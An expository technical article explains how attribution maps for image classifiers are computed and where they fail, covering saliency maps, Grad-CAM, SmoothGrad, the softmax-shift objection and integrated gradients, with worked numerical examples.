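# Saliency maps, integrated gradients and attention rollout: locating the image regions behind a classifier's decision

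## Attribution maps and the image classifiers they explain

An attribution map scores each pixel or small patch of an image by how much it supposedly contributed to a classifier's output. Researchers compute these maps because an image classifier returns a label without indicating which parts of the image led to it. The scores have the same layout as the image, so people usually display them as a heatmap over it.

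Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, open with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The categories of their classifier include "tiger cat" and "boxer". If it labels the photograph "tiger cat", the label alone does not show which pixels produced it. The cat's stripes are a sensible guess, but its ears, the dog or part of the floor could also have mattered. One can also ask which pixels count in favour of "boxer", even though the classifier did not give that label. The class whose score a map explains is the target class, and Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note that it need not be the predicted one. A method is class-specific if its map changes when the target class changes.

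### Logits, softmax and the gradient

A classifier first computes one unbounded number per class, the logit, written S_c for class c. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The difference between a logit and a probability matters for explanation because the probability of one class depends on the evidence for all the others. Suppose an image of a cat and a dog gets a logit of 4 for "tiger cat" and 3 for "boxer", with every other class far below. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If someone covers the dog and the "boxer" logit drops to 1, the probability of "tiger cat" rises to 0.95, although its logit is still 4.

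Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated artificial images that maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because an optimiser can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. They also used the logit for their attribution maps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead define attribution for an output between 0 and 1, which fits a probability but generally not a logit.

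A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three colour values per pixel. The gradient of S_c with respect to the pixels is a list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when one colour value changes and everything else stays put. Close to the photograph I₀, the gradient w gives a linear approximation of the classifier:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

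An entry of 0.02 means that raising that colour value by one unit raises the logit by about 0.02. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass. Here it carries the calculation back to the image and leaves the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses the derivatives to adjust them. The approximation is only good for small changes, so it can't be relied on to predict the effect of blacking out the cat.

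The gradient of the probability is a different object:

∂P_c/∂I = P_c (∂S_c/∂I − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂I)

The gradient of a class probability subtracts a weighted average of the logit gradients of all classes from the gradient of that class's logit, and it shrinks towards zero as the classifier approaches certainty. A map of the "tiger cat" probability can therefore look quite different from a map of the "tiger cat" logit.

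### Convolutional networks and their last feature map

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that convolutional networks and vision transformers have been the two dominant network designs, or backbones, in image classification over the past decade. The methods for making attribution maps depend on the intermediate values each design computes.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. The responses of one filter at every position form a feature map, a grid of numbers that keeps the layout of the image. Later layers filter the feature maps of earlier layers, and the maps become smaller and more numerous. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the last spatial stage consists of 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, according to the layer listing in *Inference of Recyclable Objects with Convolutional Neural Networks*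 (2021). The network then averages each map to a single number and computes 1,000 logits from the 2,048 averages.

Attribution maps are often built from that last grid. Selvaraju and colleagues expect it to offer the best compromise between object-level patterns, which form in deep layers, and position, which is lost in the fully connected layers that follow in many networks. The grid has low resolution, however. On a 224-pixel image, each of the 49 cells covers a square 32 pixels wide, and its value also depends on pixels well outside that square.

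### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) used a transformer to classify images. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the transformer for translation. The vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words, instead of sliding filters across the image.

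A 224 by 224 pixel image split into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 14 patches to a side, or 196 in total. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, which happens to have 768 components too in the base-sized model, ViT-B/16. The network adds a position vector to each token to record where the patch came from. It also puts an extra token, the class token (CLS), in front of the others. This is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image and contains no pixel data.

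The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, after which the classifier computes the logits from the class token alone. Information from the photograph can therefore affect the label only by reaching that token. The other 196 final tokens have no effect on the logits, so the gradient of a logit with respect to them is zero.

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

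A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

The entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key. Softmax turns each row into positive weights A_ij that sum to one, and row i of the output O is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. Each query and key has d components, 64 in ViT-B/16. If these components behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. Dividing by √d, which is 8 here, counteracts this.

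The matrix A is the attention matrix, 197 by 197 in this example. To turn its class-token row into a map, one can drop the class token's own entry, arrange the remaining 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid, and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. But A_ij is only the weight on token j's value vector. A value vector close to zero adds almost nothing even when its weight is large, and a value vector can lower the "tiger cat" logit as well as raise it. Chefer and colleagues call reducing attention to these weights "myopic".

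Each layer runs 12 attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. It then joins their outputs and mixes them with another linear map. Across 12 layers, the heads produce 144 attention matrices for one photograph, containing about 5.6 million attention weights in total. Anyone who wants a single map has to decide how to combine them.

Each layer also contains a small two-layer network, the MLP, which processes every token separately. Written out for the tokens z that enter a layer, the steps are

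z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

The "+ z" and "+ z′" terms are residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. A token therefore keeps its earlier content even where the attention matrix gives it little weight on itself, so a map based only on attention matrices misses the information that these connections carry.

LN stands for layer normalisation, a technique from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the formula for one token x as

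LN(x)_i = γ_i (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_i

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's own components, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. Doubling every component of x leaves the result practically unchanged. The divisor depends on all the components at once, which is awkward for anyone who wants to split a token into separate contributions from separate patches.

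Later transformers depart from this layout. Nishankar and colleagues describe Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, and EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear formula that needs less computation. Neither has a single attention matrix that links a class token to the whole image. *HiLRP* (2026) sorts attribution methods by what they assume about the model: some need a final spatial feature map, some need softmax attention over a class token, and gradient methods need little more than a smoothly behaved gradient.

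### Three questions about the same photograph

Two maps of the cat and dog can differ without either being miscalculated, because their makers wanted to know different things.

The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel measures how the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. A saliency map, as the term is used here, is made from a single gradient, so it measures sensitivity. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that this makes plain gradients unsuitable for finding the effect each feature had on a particular prediction.

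A pixel's contribution is how much of the classifier's score it accounts for, and measuring it requires a reference point. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For images, they propose a black picture as the baseline that represents absence. Their method, integrated gradients, averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the photograph. Its attributions sum to the output at the photograph minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead passes the target score backwards through the network, with each layer distributing its share to the layer before it.

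*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the second looks almost ten times as important. But if the person puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 100, measured from a baseline of no investment. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much each extra unit invested would add, while the contributions measure how much of the predicted capital came from each investment.

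*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, in general, no single saliency map can both satisfy completeness and meet even a weak requirement to reflect local sensitivity. This is because a map of D inputs has only D numbers, while even a linear model has D weights and a constant.

Transformer layers mix information between tokens. After the first layer, token 57 no longer holds patch 57 alone, and the mixture grows in higher layers, so a large weight on token 57 in layer 8 is not a weight on patch 57 alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input, and tried it on text models. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the idea as a graph whose edges are attention weights. Rollout multiplies the weights along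 each path from an input token to a later one, then adds the products. This calculation doesn't use a class score, so rollout gives the same map for "tiger cat" and "boxer", as Chefer and colleagues point out.

Baehrens and colleagues published a forerunner in 2010, and Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient-based attribution for deep image classifiers in December 2013. Relevance propagation followed in 2015, Grad-CAM in 2016 and integrated gradients in 2017. Attention rollout appeared in May 2020, and Chefer and colleagues' class-specific method for transformers appeared that December. *Playing the network backward* (2026) dates AttnLRP, which extends relevance propagation to attention, to 2024.

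### Faithfulness and localisation

If most of the boxer dogs in the training photographs lay on sofas, a classifier could learn to output "boxer" when it detects a sofa. The sofa would be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label without belonging to the object. A correct map for "boxer" would then highlight the sofa, and a map that outlined the dog would be wrong even if it looked convincing.

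Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the classifier uses, and localisation is how well it matches where people mark the object. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, define localisation by comparing the map with a reference region, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour. They define faithfulness by altering the regions that the map ranks highly and checking whether the output changes.

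The brain scans that Akter and colleagues work with are a real counterpart to the sofa. Earlier research had found that a classifier can predict the type of tumour in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour, using cues from anatomy and from how the dataset's makers chose the slices. A doctor would like the heatmap to highlight the tumour, but if the classifier relies on the surroundings, such a heatmap hides that reliance, which the doctor needs to know about. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, likewise warn that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful one can expose an unwanted shortcut.

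Early work distinguished less strictly between an object's location and the evidence a classifier uses. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to correspond to the object's location, and they used their maps to find objects. That expectation is reasonable only to the extent that the classifier relies on the object. Context can also be legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly whose map also highlights the leaf it sits on. A classifier that ignores the background may still use only part of the object. Chefer and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a map should cover every pixel of the object or only the few regions that led the classifier to choose the label.

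A heatmap that highlights the sofa may therefore mean that the classifier relies on the sofa, or that the attribution method put the scores in the wrong place. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished faults in the classifier from faults in the attribution method, or either from side effects of altering the image. They turned instead to axioms, formal conditions that any attribution method should meet.

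## Saliency maps from a single gradient

Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map needs one forward pass and one backward pass through a trained classifier. Most of the other methods in this section change one step of that calculation.

### The saliency map step by step

Take the photograph of the cat and the dog, with "tiger cat" as the target class. A forward pass computes the logits. Backpropagation then starts from the "tiger cat" logit alone and runs back to the image, which gives the gradient w, with three numbers per pixel. To get a single score, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each number and keep the largest of the three:

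M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

where i and j give the pixel's position and k runs over red, green and blue. A pixel with gradients of 0.01, −0.03 and 0.02 gets a score of 0.03. For their published maps, they did this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged the results.

They justify the method with a linear classifier, S_c(I) = w · I + b, where the size of each weight is a natural measure of its pixel's importance. For a deep network, they use a linear approximation around the given image, so the brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change most raises or lowers the logit.

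Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the map no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They suggest that the sign depends on context, since for the class "ball", a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white on black.

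A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so a colour scale stretched to fit them can leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile.

### Why the maps look noisy

Saliency maps typically show scattered bright dots, only loosely concentrated on the object. The classifier may actually depend on those scattered pixels. Another possible explanation is saturation, where an important feature has almost no gradient because the logit has levelled off. Smilkov and colleagues proposed a third, that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the input.

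Their explanation is based on the ReLU, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which many networks apply after each convolution to replace negative numbers with zero. A network built from convolutions and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within a region of image space and jumps at the border. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added noise to an image, always too faint to see. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably.

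Max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window, adds to the problem. In the backward pass, the position that held the largest value receives the whole gradient, and its neighbours receive zero gradient. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found a checkerboard pattern in gradients behind max-pooling layers and much less high-frequency noise after replacing max-pooling with average-pooling. The paper proposes filtering the high frequencies out of the map.

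Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether the noise marks useful evidence. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the originals, but its saliency maps were not zero on the patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, which is fair if a bright pixel is supposed to mean useful evidence. The gradient itself is still correct, because the network hasn't learned to ignore the random pixels and changing them would change the logit.

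Kim and colleagues also followed the gradient back through the layers and found that irrelevant regions often had small gradients in the high layers, which grew through repeated multiplication on the way to the image. These findings don't settle how much of the noise in an ordinary map reflects something the classifier learned, which *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes as uncertain.

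### Gradient times input

The simplest variant, x ⊙ ∂S_c/∂x, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding colour value. The product is meant to measure how much each value contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to that value. In a linear classifier with weights w_i and no constant term, the products x_i w_i add up exactly to the score.

The product also tends to look sharper, but that sharpness can come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most of the pixels were zero.

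Gradient times input gives every pixel with value zero a score of zero. If zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. Many classifiers first subtract the average colour from the image, so zero encodes a mid-tone instead. The method therefore has an implicit baseline, which is whatever colour zero encodes.

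### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other variants change the backward pass. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) developed the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which carries a unit's activation back to the image to show what units in a network's intermediate layers respond to. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same calculation as backpropagation except at the ReLUs.

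Let x be the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, and R the signal that arrives at its output in the backward pass. The ordinary gradient passes R on if x was positive. The deconvnet ignores x and passes R on if R is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which requires both x and R to be positive. For four units, the rules give:

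| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| R, backward pass | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gradient | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the first column, the unit was active and lowered the score. The ordinary gradient keeps that information, but both alternatives discard it at every layer, so their result is no longer the derivative of the logit, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A value of 0.03 in a guided backpropagation map is therefore not a rate of change.

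Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, but it often failed on images with a uniform background. It is also doubtful whether the maps explain the label. Selvaraju and colleagues found the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" nearly identical, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps barely changed when they randomised the network's weights.

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, Rectified Gradient, which passes R on only if the product of R and the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at a high percentile within each layer, the 98th in their main comparisons. At a threshold of zero, the method becomes guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative scores removed. Raising the threshold concentrated the maps on smaller regions, such as the spots on a butterfly's wing. A clean background in these maps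 is therefore partly a result of the chosen threshold.

### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages over many of them. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the photograph, compute the gradient M_c, and repeat:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M_c(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

They recommend a noise level σ of 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values. On a scale from 0 to 255, this is a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 50, which is plainly visible. They saw little further change beyond n = 50 copies. A map made from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* also uses about 50 samples, with noise of 5 to 20%.

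With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a smoothed logit, which is the average logit over all noisy copies of the photograph. If the original gradient fluctuates mostly at random, averaging cancels the fluctuations, but not if one takes absolute values first. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad changes nothing.

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare against, and evaluated SmoothGrad by eye. They inspected 200 random images and judged its maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, with the greatest benefit for objects on a uniform background. They also found that adding noise to the images during training made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. Changing the classifier can therefore also make a map smoother, even if the explanation method stays the same.

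VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean:

V_c(x) = Varᵢ[M_c(x + εᵢ)]

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. A pixel whose gradient is large but constant scores zero, as does every pixel in a linear classifier. For a smooth network and small noise, the score of input j is approximately σ² Σ_l (∂²S_c/∂x_j∂x_l)², so it depends on how fast the gradient changes and not on the gradient itself. Adebayo and colleagues cite an analysis by Seo and colleagues that reaches the same conclusion. A bright pixel in a VarGrad map is one whose influence depends strongly on the exact values of the image.

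### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, before the gradient reaches the pixels. If A^k is the k-th feature map of that layer and Z its number of cells, Selvaraju and colleagues first average the gradient over the cells to get one weight per map, or channel:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

They then add up the feature maps with these weights and remove the negative values:

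L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

A channel that responds to stripes might have a positive weight for "tiger cat", so its active cells would add to the map, while active cells in a channel with a negative weight subtract from it. Selvaraju and colleagues apply a final ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and maps made without the ReLU sometimes covered more than the target class.

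ResNet-50 averages each feature map before it computes the logits, so the gradient is the same in all 49 cells of a map. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same result as an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), apart from a constant factor and the final ReLU. In other networks the gradient can vary between cells, and averaging it loses information. If the gradient is +1 in the left half of a feature map and −1 in the right half, α_k is zero and the channel disappears from the saliency map. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell before adding up the channels (Cai, 2025, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*).

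The grid is coarse even in VGG, another widely used convolutional network, whose last convolutional layers have 14 by 14 cells. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph gives soft blobs that may cover the cat but can't separate its stripes from the fur between them. An earlier layer may have a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers distinguished much less well between classes. Their alternative, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map, so the fine detail comes from a map that hardly depends on the class.

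In a vision transformer, patch tokens replace the feature map, as Eshghi and colleagues describe. For ViT-B/16, one drops the class token and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, with their 768 components as channels. The formulas stay the same. The tokens must be taken before the final layer's output, for example as they enter the last layer, because the gradient for every patch token is zero at that output. The layers below have already mixed the tokens, so a bright cell may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the photograph. Swin has no class token and averages its final tokens, so Grad-CAM can use its last grid directly. Cai tested Grad-CAM on four sizes of Swin and eight convolutional networks.

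### The softmax-shift objection

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised an objection that applies to any map made from the gradient of a single logit. Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to every logit:

S̃_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x) for every class k

The probabilities stay the same, because the factor exp(g) cancels:

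P̃_c = exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(g) exp(S_c) / (exp(g) Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c

The gradient of each logit does change:

∇S̃_c = ∇S_c + ∇g

Suppose g is a large multiple of the brightness of the top left pixel. The new classifier gives every image the same label with the same confidence as the old one, but that pixel is now brighter than the cat in every saliency map. Since g can be any differentiable function, it can add any pattern to the map. SmoothGrad doesn't remove the pattern, because its map still includes the average of ∇g.

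Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this with VGG19, a VGG network with 19 weight layers, pretrained on ImageNet. They summed the activations across all channels in the upper left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits moved to the upper left corner, whether the target class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from the probabilities did not move.

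The altered network's probabilities don't depend on the added term, so the corner isn't a spurious feature behind the decision. The map misrepresents the decision, even though the logit does depend on the corner. The demonstration covers only a handful of images and a deliberate alteration, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. Lerma and Lucas think it could arise by accident. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't penalize a shared term.

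A milder version of this problem can occur without tampering. If raising the contrast of a region increases all 1,000 logits equally, the region will be bright in the map of every class, even though the change in contrast doesn't affect any probability.

### Differentiating probabilities or logit differences

The obvious reply is to differentiate something that the shift leaves alone. The difference between two logits qualifies, since g cancels in S_cat − S_boxer. So does the probability, because one can rearrange the earlier formula for its gradient into

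∇P_c = P_c Σ_{k≠c} P_k (∇S_c − ∇S_k)

Every term contains a difference between two logit gradients, so ∇g cancels. Cai derives that the Grad-CAM map of a probability, before the final ReLU, is also a weighted sum of differences between the target's logit map and those of the other classes. In Cai's example, the logit map for "tiger cat" on ResNet-18 also highlighted the boxer, but the probability map did not. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes the probability gradient as a weighted contrastive explanation of why the classifier chose this class over the others.

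However, this gradient vanishes when the classifier is nearly certain. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that ResNet-18 labels with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. Stretching the colour scale may not fix such a map, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores this probability as exactly 1, so the factor 1 − P_c that multiplies the target logit's gradient becomes zero.

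Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. Its gradient, ∇P_c / P_c, helps when the target class has a very low probability but still vanishes as the probability approaches 1. In their preliminary tests, the maps rarely differed noticeably from those of the plain probability. Cai instead adds the logit to the log-probability. This restores the axolotl but also brings back the shift problem, because the added logit contains g.

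A logit difference has neither defect, but someone has to choose the comparison class. Finer-CAM, a method in Eshghi and colleagues' review, compares the target with a similar class. One can also compare it with all other classes at once by differentiating the log-odds, log(P_c / (1 − P_c)). This gives

∇S_c − Σ_{k≠c} q_k ∇S_k, with q_k = P_k / (1 − P_c)

The weights q_k sum to one, so g cancels, and they don't shrink as the classifier becomes more certain. Computing them from the logits of the other classes rather than from the stored probabilities avoids the rounding problem.

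Researchers disagree on which output works best in practice. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that average gradients along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse in its tests, where CAM methods did better with probabilities and path methods did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated.

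Using probabilities doesn't make gradients reliable in general, either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function, ε sin(mx), to the training loss changes the loss by at most ε but can change its gradient by up to mε per input. If m is large enough, two classifiers that behave almost identically can have very different gradients.

### Why ordinary gradients still look structured

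If logit gradients can take any form without affecting the classification, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks resemble the objects in the photograph at all. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation begins by treating a classifier as a model of images. One can read exp(S_c(x)) as an unnormalised probability density, which is high for images that are typical of class c. If all classes are equally common, then

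∇ log p(x | c) = ∇S_c(x)

Under this reading, the logit gradient points towards images more typical of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that the gradient looks structured because this implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using an 18-layer ResNet with 78.0% accuracy. They trained one version with score matching, a penalty that pulls the gradient of the implicit density towards that of the real data, and another with a penalty that does the opposite. Accuracy fell to 72.2% and 74.9% respectively. The first network's gradients looked more like the objects, and the second's were the noisiest of all.

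They then used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average colour, and measured how well the original network still classified the images. The score-matched network's gradients identified dispensable pixels better than the original network's gradients did. This is a problem for anyone who treats a sensible-looking map as evidence about the particular network being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. Where their use is unavoidable, they recommend networks trained with score matching or with a penalty on large gradients.

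The experiments support a link between the implicit density and how the maps look, but they don't isolate it, because score matching also penalises large gradients. A network trained with only a gradient penalty, and no explicit density term, also produced clear maps. When Srinivas and Fleuret generated images by following each network's gradients, a separate classifier recognised 80.1% of those from the gradient-penalty network, 72.8% from the score-matched one and 59.5% from the original. They take this to mean that the gradient penalty improves the density model indirectly, but smoothness alone might also explain the clearer maps. It is still unclear why ordinary training should produce a realistic density. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, may itself discourage large gradients.

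## Integrated gradients and the axioms behind it

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient at the photograph with an average of the gradients on the way there from a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues show why this helps with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x has to account for the whole rise because it is the only input. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 there. SmoothGrad would help only if its noise were strong enough to push some copies of the input below 1.

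Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives x an attribution of 1.

### The formula and the sum that approximates it

For a classifier output F, a photograph x and a baseline x′, the attribution of colour value i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The factor in front is the difference between the colour value and its baseline. The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline image to the input image. If the baseline is black, the point at α = 0.3 is the same photograph at 30% of its brightness, so the integral averages the gradients over copies of the photograph that range from black to full brightness.

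Nobody can solve this integral by hand for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over m equally spaced images:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though 100 to 1,000 were used for a highly nonlinear translation network. Each pixel gets three signed scores, one per colour channel, which are combined to draw a map.

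### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point on the line, so that g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) the output at the photograph. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right:

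F(x) − F(x′) = Σ_i IG_i(x)

If the probability of "tiger cat" is 0.73 for the photograph and 0.001 for a black image, the 150,528 attributions add up to 0.729. One can also add up the attributions for just part of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, and report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

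A feature's attribution can differ from the amount by which the score would fall if that feature were missing. For F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), each variable gets an attribution of 1/2, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1. The whole increase is a joint effect of the two variables, and it is divided between them because completeness requires the attributions to sum to it.

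The proof by Sundararajan and colleagues also assumes that F is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase function climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They repair the proof by requiring F to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. Networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling meet this condition.

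Integrated gradients also require F to be differentiable at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails this if the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because it has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂. Software still returns a number, but the result depends on how the function is written. Under the usual convention that the ReLU's derivative at zero is 0, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, while the equivalent ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁. An exact tie along a whole line should be rare in photographs, but pixels with identical colours produce ties.

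### Checking the sum

The function F = x₁x₂² shows how far off the discrete sum can be. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the line consists of the points (t, t), so the derivatives are x₂² = t² for x₁ and 2x₁x₂ = 2t² for x₂. Their integrals are

IG₁ = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3

IG₂ = ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

and they add up to 1, as they should. With m steps, the sum above gives a total of (m + 1)(2m + 1)/(2m²) instead:

| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
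|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.938 | 1.406 |
| 20 | 0.359 | 0.718 | 1.076 |
| 300 | 0.335 | 0.670 | 1.005 |
| Exact | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 |

The total is too high because the sum uses the gradient at the far end of each interval, and these gradients grow along the line. This function needs at least 31 steps to come within the 5% margin, so 20 are not enough. For the saturated network, the gradient drops along the line, so the total is too low, at 0.5 with 4 steps and 0.9 with 20. Using the gradient at the middle of each interval is much more accurate for both. With only 4 steps, the totals are 0.98 for the first function and 1 for the saturated network.

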